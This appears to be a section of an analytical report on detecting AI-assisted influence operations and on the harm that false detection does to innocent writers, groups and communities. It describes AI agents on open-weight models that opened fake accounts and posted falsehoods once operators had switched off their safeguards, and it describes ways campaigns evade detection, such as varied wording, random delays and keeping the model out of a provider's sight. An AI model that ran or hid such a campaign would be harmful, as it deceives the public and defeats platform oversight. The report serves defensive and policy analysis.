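Four accounts stood out because they wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of the total, although they made up 0.02% of users. That volume is good evidence of automation, which is normal on Moltbook, but it does not show that the accounts belonged together. The timing of their comments is stronger evidence of that. At least two of the four commented on the same post in 877 cases, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments and about three-quarters of the gaps under a minute. A script that goes through a list of posts, commenting from each account in turn, would produce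 this pattern. Nearly all the comments with usable timestamps were posted on a single day, 5 February.

The four accounts' comments, however, were more varied than usual, so a test for repetitive text would have ranked the accounts as less suspicious than average. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, comments by the same account had an average similarity of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for a typical account. Comments by different accounts among the four were about as dissimilar, at 0.160. Li suggests that the accounts had several operators or that someone deliberately varied their instructions.

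The timing evidence covers only a small part of the activity. If each of the four accounts commented at most once on each of the 877 posts, those posts contain at most 3,508 of their comments, less than 3% of the total. The accounts reacted unusually fast, about 12 minutes after a post appeared, compared with 2.4 hours for other users. Unrelated bots that react this fast would sometimes comment close together too, so measuring the gaps between them would show how unusual a 12-second gap is.

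Li also uses timing to decide which agents acted without human prompting, a harder task. The software behind most Moltbook agents wakes them at fixed intervals, so Li treats evenly spaced posts as a sign of autonomy and irregular ones as a sign that a person intervened. The main evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li attributes this to the regular agents having to wait for their owners to log them in.

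However, the share of regular agents also rose after the restart, from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% in the following days. Li attributes this to regular agents needing no manual reconfiguration. The two explanations contradict each other, so the shutdown is poor evidence that regular timing identifies autonomous agents. An operator could also disguise regular timing by adding random delays. The short gaps between accounts are a more useful signal because they concern how accounts relate to each other, although random delays would weaken that signal too.

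### What a model provider can see

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can see what campaign operators ask it to do, including requests that never lead to a public post. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations, one run from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operators controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center's local employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians and produced much of its material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. However, according to Bot Mutiny's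 *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior.

Those reports gave OpenAI the operators' own account of their secret work. In one, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima a forged order from the education authority to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. Such checks are necessary because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, the reports gave information about influence campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia.

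Neither of the main approaches to detection would have helped much here, because the deception was about who controlled the center. A per-post detector would have correctly classified most of the center's research as human-written, and a coordination test would have found the staff of a small organisation sharing its work.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and to write pitches to editors. A current detector might have flagged some articles, but honest freelancers also use chatbots to polish their English. Each byline also averaged only 14 articles over 15 months, which left little activity to search for patterns.

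Location data contradicted at least one of the invented identities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer. Instagram's transparency page placed the account in Iran, and X's showed that it connected through an Android app in West Asia. An American writer might live in Iran, so the location data alone would not prove the identity was false, but it supports what OpenAI saw in the operators' requests.

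The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew little engagement. OpenAI rates the impact of operations from 1 to 6. It gave the comments a 2, the planted articles a 4 and the Russian operation a 5, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted. Tools for finding fake accounts look for activity like the comments, which seem to have had the least impact. OpenAI also reports that, across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that reached real media outlets tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts.

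The news coverage doesn't make clear what first led OpenAI to the two groups. In an earlier case, described in OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025), the company banned accounts linked to a Chinese operation after a tip from Meta. An AI provider can also connect activity that looks unrelated from outside. In a case reported in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that only the company's view of the operators' AI use linked their tweets to their news articles.

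### Agents on open-weight models

A provider loses this view when operators run the model themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it on private computers. In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in The New York Times that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built AI agents on Chinese open-weight models (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*).

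According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves, then filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The officials called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating the messages. People still chose the goals and, in most cases, switched off the safeguards that would normally have stopped the models.

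The Iranian campaign was active in the first half of 2026. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a shortened version of the Times article, describes how its accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities. They posted memes and attacks on Republicans, tagged journalists and politicians, and gained nearly 80,000 followers. It is unclear how many of those followers were real people. The sources describe all the campaigns as crude but give little detail about why.

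One of the two Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv. The officials say its agents created thousands of accounts, some for and some against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. But in The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek says IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research and gave agents control of them. He says only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and the agents' attempts to increase engagement were not very successful.

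The disagreement affects which signals would work. If agents opened the accounts, a platform could look for batches of new accounts, as Alethea did. Bought accounts may have varied creation dates and years of ordinary activity, so a sudden change of subject or login location would be a better clue.

Little is public about how anyone detected the campaigns. American intelligence agencies, technology companies and security experts all helped trace them. Meta reported in August 2026 that it had seen Iranian and Israeli campaigns using AI, but gave no details. The clue might have been shared devices, a burst of new accounts or a tip from an informant. The campaigns therefore show that operators have used agents in this way, but do not support any particular detection method.

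Open-weight models take several kinds of evidence away from the defender:

- No provider receives the operators' requests, so nobody outside the operation can read drafts or internal reports like those in the Russian case.
- There is no chatbot account for a company to ban, and nobody can switch the model off remotely.
- Operators can leave out watermarks and fine-tune the model in private.

Platforms still have evidence to work with, because agents need accounts, internet connections and perhaps phone numbers, and have to publish where other people can see them. Operators who rent computing power may also leave payment records with the hosting company. Some may keep using commercial chatbots for convenience. The Russian operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach ChatGPT for office work, even though people produced much of their campaign's material.

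The agent campaigns may not be typical. Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, found that China and Russia each had between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts on X throughout 2024–2026, with no major increase. The number of posts from these accounts fell by half. The company concludes that operators are reusing old accounts for new campaigns and not widely using agents to create accounts. But its figures cover only the accounts it identified, so a stable count could also mean that newer accounts are harder to find.

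### Combining clusters with synthetic content

A platform can require evidence of both coordination and machine-made content before it acts. In *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, Mathur, Liu and colleagues describe a system that Google designed for a video platform. It looks for groups of channels that probably share an operator and also publish machine-made videos. The system mainly targets spam, scams and disturbing content, so it doesn't test the approach on political campaigns, but a similar design could be useful against them.

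The system works in these steps:

1. One component groups accounts by technical signals and behaviour, such as how they use Google's interfaces and when they are active. The aim is to find accounts that the same person or script controls.
2. Another component scores the content for signs of synthetic production.
3. A cluster becomes a candidate if the evidence of common control is strong and a certain percentage of its channels show similar synthetic patterns.
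4. A language model condenses each channel's images, sound and transcripts into a short summary, along with information such as how fast the channel uploads.
5. A version of Google's Gemini that the team fine-tuned for this task judges the channel from that summary.
6. The system acts automatically on channels with very high scores, approves those that seem harmless, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

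Mathur and colleagues do not give the percentage in step 3 or the cut-offs in step 6. They set the cut-offs for automatic action so that precision would be between 92% and 95%. For stories read by a synthetic voice, 95% of the channels that the model marked as violations were real violations, and it found 83% of all violations. For sexual content, it had the same precision but found only 68% of violations. Automatic approval was less accurate for violent content that raises child-safety concerns. Its precision was 72%, so 28% of what the model approved should not have passed.

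These figures cover only the content model, not how often the system groups innocent channels together or wrongly removes an entire cluster. Such errors could be serious because one mistaken cluster of fifty channels would affect all fifty at once. The paper also reports an "overturn rate" below 1% without defining it. If the rate refers to successful appeals, it leaves out wrongly removed creators who never appealed.

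Requiring both signals helps mainly because few honest users may show both. In the earlier example of 100 campaign accounts among 100,000, a perfect coordination detector had a precision of only 9% because it also flagged about 1,000 honest accounts that openly posted together. If 10% of honest accounts publish AI content, and the share is the same among those that post together, only about 100 honest accounts show both signals, and precision rises to 50%.

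That assumption may be too optimistic. A small studio might run twenty AI-narrated channels from one office, and a union might give all its members the same chatbot to draft posts. Both would meet the two conditions, so the requirement protects individuals who experiment with AI better than it protects honest groups that do. It would also miss a covert campaign whose staff write everything themselves.

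### Why known campaigns are a biased sample

The public record contains only campaigns that somebody noticed. Most of those described here made a visible mistake, behaved conspicuously or used a provider that monitors its customers. Suppose 50 campaigns are careless and 50 are careful, and investigators catch 60% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. They will find about 30 careless campaigns and two or three careful ones, so more than 90% of the known campaigns will be careless, even though only half of all campaigns are.

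The investigators' methods also affect which clues appear in the record. A search for refusal messages finds networks that post refusal messages, and a provider finds operations that use its model. Counts of how often each clue comes first would therefore reflect where people looked more than which signals work best. Readers of r/ChangeMyView, for example, never reported suspecting the Zurich researchers' bots, so a record that depended on readers' suspicions would not have included them.

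Platforms and providers could estimate how many campaigns they miss by comparing their lists. Suppose a provider independently found 30 campaigns, a platform found 40, and 10 were on both lists. The platform found a third of the provider's campaigns. If it also found a third of all campaigns, there were about 120, and the two companies together missed about 60. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

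An estimate of the number of campaigns based on the overlap between the two companies' lists would probably be too low. Careless campaigns are easier for both companies to find, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance. Tips such as the one Meta gave OpenAI add to the overlap, so the companies would have to record what each had found before exchanging leads. Campaigns that use open-weight models would never appear on the provider's list, so comparing the lists would not show how many of them exist.

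## Who is wrongly flagged and what it costs them

Platforms could catch more campaigns by flagging more accounts, but some of those accounts would belong to innocent people. In the debate about the driving charge, a detector might label a nurse's own words as AI text. A moderator might correctly recognise that an immigrant used a chatbot to write a post but wrongly conclude that the immigrant belongs to a campaign. A coordination test might flag a union whose members openly post together as a covert network. A more accurate AI-text detector would protect the nurse, but not the immigrant or the union.

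### Human writing labelled as AI

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, the detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors misclassified were unusually predictable to a language model. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays.

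In Czech, however, *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers.

More recent tests show very large differences between detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native English writers had sent to an academic editing company. The table gives the false-positive rates of five of these detectors on manuscripts from 2018–2022, before and after a human editor corrected the text.

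| Detector | Original manuscript | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank, a simple word-probability score | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Park and colleagues used the detectors' standard settings, so a rate of 100% probably reflects an unsuitable cut-off. They also had no comparison group of native writers, so the study cannot measure bias against non-native ones. It does show that hiring a human editor can make an accusation more or less likely, depending on the detector. The size of that effect is uncertain because two tables in the paper give different figures.

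Commercial detectors do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an institution should first decide what false-positive rate it can accept and then choose a detector. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. Open-source tools in the same study misclassified up to 78% of human text (BFI, 2025). However, Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial tools lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, which would include many social media posts.

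The research group Epoch AI also tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%). A detector that flagged none of the 495 could still wrongly flag about 0.6% of human passages in general. The detectors missed much more AI text when a model imitated a particular author, so a careful operator may avoid detection by a tool that still occasionally flags honest people.

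*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The 2020–2022 applications predate any wide use of ChatGPT, so almost every AI verdict on them must be wrong. The ranges in the table cover those three years.

| Verdict that counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay |
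|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Treating "mixed" as an accusation multiplies the number of innocent applicants flagged, in Pangram's case by about 18 to 32. The risk of a false flag also rises with the number of texts a person submits. Applicants submitted about five essays each, so their risk was roughly five times the risk for one essay. An active social media user might write 1,000 posts, which at a false-positive rate of 0.1% per post would mean a 63% chance of at least one false flag if errors are independent. A rule that punished accounts for a single flagged post would therefore punish most honest users who post that much.

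Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. GPTZero made so few errors that a small difference could have gone unnoticed, but a bias like the one reported in 2023 would have been obvious.

Other groups may still face higher rates. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from communities about autism and the rest from general ones. A detector flagged 1.9% of the autism communities' posts and 1.5% of the others. With every post cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The detector dates from 2019, and some of the posts are recent enough that a model may have written them, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. Repeating the test with Pangram on the older posts would be easy.

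### Defending a story with drafts

Three literary prizes faced AI accusations in 2026. In May, people accused Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer, of using AI to write the story that had won the Caribbean region of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes how the accusation spread on Bluesky, Reddit and X, with a verdict from the AI detector Pangram and complaints about the story's dashes and "not this, but that" phrases. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude about it, and Claude answered that a human had almost certainly not produced it unaided. Nazir denied using AI. He said that he could not type for long because of chronic illness, so he dictated his work to speech-to-text software and edited it very little.

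The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. In June, its director-general said the foundation was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories. Farook (2026) explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation did not use AI tools because of concerns about ownership and consent for unpublished work. Scroll.in reported that Granta nevertheless stopped publishing the prize's winners.

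In October, The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, said in the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) that she heard of the allegation on a Friday and that the article appeared that Sunday. Investigators then spent a month on interviews, drafts and timestamps, and established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). Kundizeza kept the award, but the prize will now require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). He told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram score.

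The Atlantic defended its article by noting that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winners as human. That is weak evidence by itself, because a detector that wrongly flags 11% of human stories would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 25 if they were human. The larger tests are better evidence that Pangram is rarely wrong. Even so, a detector that errs once in 10,000 stories will eventually flag an honest prizewinner if people run it on enough winning stories. Drafts cannot completely rule out AI use, but unlike a general error rate, they are evidence about the particular story in question.

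In the third case, the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, investigated the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien and dropped his novel from their longlist, although he denied using AI.

NPR notes that all the accused authors were nonwhite, and Wakatama calls the pattern racism. Even a detector with the same error rate for every group can lead to unequal accusations if people test some writers more than others. Suppose two groups have each written 10,000 stories without AI, and the detector's false-positive rate is 0.1%. If accusers check every story by the first group and a tenth of those by the second, the detector will wrongly flag about ten stories from the first group and one from the second.

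Fear of being accused can also change how people write. Global Voices describes a Trinidadian student who complains that her school's AI checker flags her best work, so she adds errors on purpose and loses marks for them.

Both cleared authors had drafts and an institution willing to spend a month on their case, but the nurse who types thirty words on a phone has neither.

### When readers suspect AI

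Readers' suspicions can also lead to wrongful flags, especially if a platform acts on user reports. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community that judges whether images and videos are real. Some members test the others by posting items whose origin they already know. Commenters who explained their verdicts on these items were right 66% of the time. The published error rates imply that about 45% of verdicts on real items were wrong, compared with 22% of verdicts on AI ones.

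The community as a whole did somewhat better, judging 72% of 285 items correctly. It also wrongly flagged real items more often than it missed AI ones, calling 55 of 166 real items AI and missing 24 of 119 AI items. Over the year, its odds of misjudging a real item rose by about 16% a month, while it seemed to get better at recognising AI items. Members were becoming more suspicious of everything, which helps them catch fakes but harms honest posters.

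Discussion helped when someone traced an item to its source. Only 4% of the individual explanations cited this kind of evidence, compared with 21% of a bot's summaries of whole discussions. A short original opinion has no earlier source to find, so readers who suspect the nurse would have only the wording to judge by.

Some racial groups may also face more suspicion than others. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relied on the teenagers' own accounts, so it does not show how many accusations were false. *BAID* (2025), which proposes a bias test for detectors, cites evidence that racial stereotypes can affect people's judgments about who used AI.

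### Honest people who write with AI

A correct AI verdict can still lead to a wrongful accusation. In the admissions study, GPTZero classified at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants in 2025 (69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones). The programme had banned AI, so these applicants had broken a rule. On a platform that allows AI help, the same verdicts would flag people who had done nothing wrong, the international group 1.8 times as often as the domestic one. Making the detector equally accurate for both groups would not remove this gap.

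Readers also penalise writing they only suspect is AI-written. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The officers' guesses had an AUC of 0.70, and about a third of the essays they suspected were ones GPTZero had not classified as AI-written. They rated suspected essays lower, even after adjustment for writing quality and for whether AI had apparently written the essay. In real admissions decisions, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, although the programme did not screen applicants with a detector. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of that gap.

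A public "AI-generated" label on a post could have a similar effect. Readers might give the immigrant's account of commuting less weight because a chatbot helped with the English, even if the account is true.

### Honest groups mistaken for campaigns

Wrongful coordination flags are harder to study because outsiders rarely see why a platform grouped accounts together. Platforms have acted against real people in well-documented cases, but nobody has an error rate comparable to those for AI-text detectors.

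In July 2018, Facebook removed an event page for a protest against a far-right rally in Washington because it had concluded that one of the organisers, a page called Resisters, was inauthentic. By Facebook's account, five legitimate pages were co-hosting the event, and more than 600 people had said they would attend. Even if Facebook was right about Resisters, real activists lost their event page.

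Twitter faced a less clear-cut case in February 2020, when it suspended 70 accounts that had posted identical messages supporting Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign. The Los Angeles Times reported that the campaign was paying people to promote Bloomberg on their own accounts. The accounts belonged to real supporters or employees, but their readers may not have known about the payments. Identical wording could not show whether the posters had disclosed their role.

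In 2020, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser published a test of Botometer, a tool that many researchers used to estimate whether a Twitter account was automated. They scored 4,134 accounts already known to be human or bot over three months. The scores changed over time, so even a cautious cut-off could misclassify people as bots. The results were also less reliable in German than in English.

An account correctly labeled a bot is not necessarily deceptive. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots. Many moderate discussions, answer commands or provide information, and Reddit's own AutoModerator has posted more than 600 million comments. Covert bots are probably underrepresented, because the study included only accounts with at least ten user votes, and malicious bots may disappear before they collect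 that many. Still, a test based only on regular timing or repeated text would flag many useful bots.

Sometimes a whole political community is accused without any platform taking action. After Ukrainian drones struck data centres of the Russian company Yandex in October 2026, viral posts claimed that accounts supporting Donald Trump, the German party AfD and Reform UK had fallen silent because people in Russia ran them. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that the most cited chart measured automated web traffic, mostly from Yandex's search crawler, and did not count social media accounts. AfD-related communities had published 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question, 4% fewer than a week earlier, which was a small change given that their Sunday totals had recently risen or fallen by as much as 38%.

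Graphika, which sells analysis of influence operations, did not rule out that Russian accounts were active in these communities, but the sudden silence that supposedly exposed them had not happened. Six of the posts together had 6.3 million views, and real supporters of these parties had no practical way to answer a claim about thousands of unnamed accounts.

### Why one error can silence a community

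Coordination detectors wrongly flag accounts in groups because they measure how closely accounts resemble each other. Suppose 100,000 honest accounts belong to 1,000 clubs of 100 members each, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of accounts on average. If the errors were independent, it would flag about 100 accounts, scattered across many clubs. The chance that any particular club would have five or more members flagged is less than one in 10 million.

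If the detector always flags either a whole club or none of it, the average is still 100 people, but the outcome varies much more. There is a 37% chance that it flags nobody, a 37% chance that it flags one club, and a 26% chance that it flags two or more. Losing a whole club removes its point of view, along with the people most likely to notice that something went wrong, whereas losing 100 scattered people barely changes any discussion.

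Correlated errors are also easy to miss in testing. If the 10,000 accounts in a trial come from 100 clubs, the trial has only 100 chances to detect this kind of mistake. About 90% of such trials would find no false positives. Researchers would need to test many separate honest groups, including unions, fan clubs and political movements, and report how many the detector flagged. TeleTwin's errors fell on different political communities depending on the detector and the period, so one average error rate is not enough.

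An individual member cannot easily disprove a group pattern. A union member flagged with 99 other accounts can prove she is real by showing a passport, but the accusation is that her account resembles the others, whose data she cannot see. She may also have coordinated with them openly. An appeal should therefore examine whether the group hid its connections or invented its members.

A platform could partly answer that question by checking a random sample of accounts. If at least half of a 100-account cluster were fake, and the check were reliable, ten randomly chosen accounts would all pass less than once in 1,000 times. If all ten passed, the platform could lift restrictions on the whole cluster without making the other 90 account holders appeal. The check would not detect a campaign that pays real people, as the Bloomberg campaign did, so an investigator would also have to look for hidden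 sponsorship.

The table compares the costs of the two methods.

| | Per-post detector | Coordination test |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by one error | One author, though a busy platform may make many errors | Potentially every honest account in a cluster |
| Where errors concentrate | Short texts, certain writing styles, or people who use the same translation tool | Groups that post together, or people who react to the same news |
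| Evidence the person can see | Their own text and perhaps a score | Often only a general accusation, because the evidence includes other people's data |
| What an appeal needs | Drafts or an editing history, which short posts seldom have | A fresh look at the whole cluster |
| Monitoring of everyone | The text of every post, which a frontier model might also use to recognise pseudonymous authors | Records of what everyone posted and when, and perhaps their devices and logins |

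### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some protection against both kinds of error. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account for breaking the rules must normally explain why. It must state the facts behind the decision, the rule the user supposedly broke, any use of automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. Because the duty covers reduced visibility, a platform generally cannot hide someone's posts in secret.

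Article 20 requires platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Platforms may not leave the answer entirely to automated systems. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, but that body's decision does not bind the platform. Small companies are largely exempt from both articles.

These rights are more useful for a complaint about one post than for one about a cluster. The platform must be as specific as is reasonably possible, but it may have good reasons to withhold other users' login data or the exact threshold, which a real operator could exploit. The explanation "Your account acted together with others" might be accurate but give the union member nothing to contest. The law also exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content from the duty to give reasons, so a group wrongly classified as a spam ring could receive no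 explanation.

Article 86 offers a partial remedy by letting users appoint a qualifying non-profit organisation to act for them. One organisation could complain for all 100 union members and argue about the pattern as a whole. The platform would still decide how much of its evidence to share.

### Identity checks

A platform could avoid accusing specific users by requiring everyone to prove that they are a real person with only one account. This would make large networks of fake accounts more expensive to run, but nearly all the burden would fall on innocent users. If 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to a campaign, 999 of every 1,000 checks would involve someone outside it.

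Some honest users would not complete the check because they lack suitable documents, distrust the platform or give up. If 3% dropped out, checking everyone would exclude about 3,000 people. If the platform checked only accounts flagged by a detector with the earlier rates of 90% true positives and 1% false positives, it would check 999 honest users and lose about 30. This targeted check would miss the ten campaign accounts that the detector did not flag.

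The users lost would probably include those with the strongest reasons to use a pseudonym, such as government critics and victims of abuse. A store of identity documents would also be valuable to hackers and governments. Cryptographic credentials could reduce this risk by letting a trusted issuer confirm that someone is a unique person without telling the platform who they are. Users would still have to enrol with the issuer, and paid operators could enrol too or rent other people's credentials. The staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency were real people, and IntelEye says it bought its 10,000 accounts.

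### Matching the response to the error rate

Instead of suspending a flagged account, a platform can ask the owner to complete a quick check, have a person review the account, or temporarily reduce how widely its posts spread. The platform can accept more mistaken flags when its response is milder.

Let h be the harm of applying a response to an innocent account, divided by the benefit of applying it to a campaign account. The response does more good than harm if:

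precision > h / (1 + h)

The table shows this calculation for a base rate of 0.1% and a true-positive rate of 90%. The values of h are illustrative because they depend on how much weight a society gives to open debate and to protection from manipulation.

| Response | Assumed h | Minimum precision | Highest tolerable false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check that the owner controls the account | 1/19 | 5% | 1.7% |
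| Human review | 1/9 | 10% | 0.8% |
| Temporarily reduced reach | 1 | 50% | 0.09% |
| Suspension | 19 | 95% | 0.005% |

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate is therefore accurate enough to trigger a quick check but far too inaccurate for suspension. If 10% of accounts belonged to the campaign, a false-positive rate of about 0.5% would be acceptable for suspension. A platform would need evidence that the campaign was that large before relaxing its standard, and should not assume so just because an election is near. Google's video system used automatic cut-offs set for a precision of 92% to 95%, which is at or below the minimum for suspension under these assumptions.

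Adding further checks can make a weak detector useful. The detector above flags 90 campaign accounts and 999 innocent ones. Suppose 80% of the campaign accounts and 5% of the innocent ones fail a second check. That leaves 72 campaign accounts and about 50 innocent ones, a precision of 59%, which is enough to justify temporarily reducing their reach. If human reviewers then confirm 90% of the remaining campaign accounts and wrongly confirm 5% of the innocent ones, about 65 campaign accounts and 2 or 3 innocent ones are left, and precision rises to about 96%.

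The calculation assumes that errors differ from step to step. If the reviewers see only the cluster diagram that triggered the flag, they may repeat the same error for the whole union. They need separate evidence, such as login records, a sponsor's payments or the union's public call to post. The initial check must also be hard for an AI agent to complete, which probably rules out simple puzzles.

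The harm ratio should be higher for a cluster than for an individual, because wrongly suspending 100 connected people also silences their group. Instead of suspending a suspected cluster, a platform could leave its posts visible but count it as one account when calculating trending topics. This would target the false impression of widespread agreement. A union wrongly treated this way could still speak to its followers, but it would lose some of the public attention that people legitimately seek by acting together.
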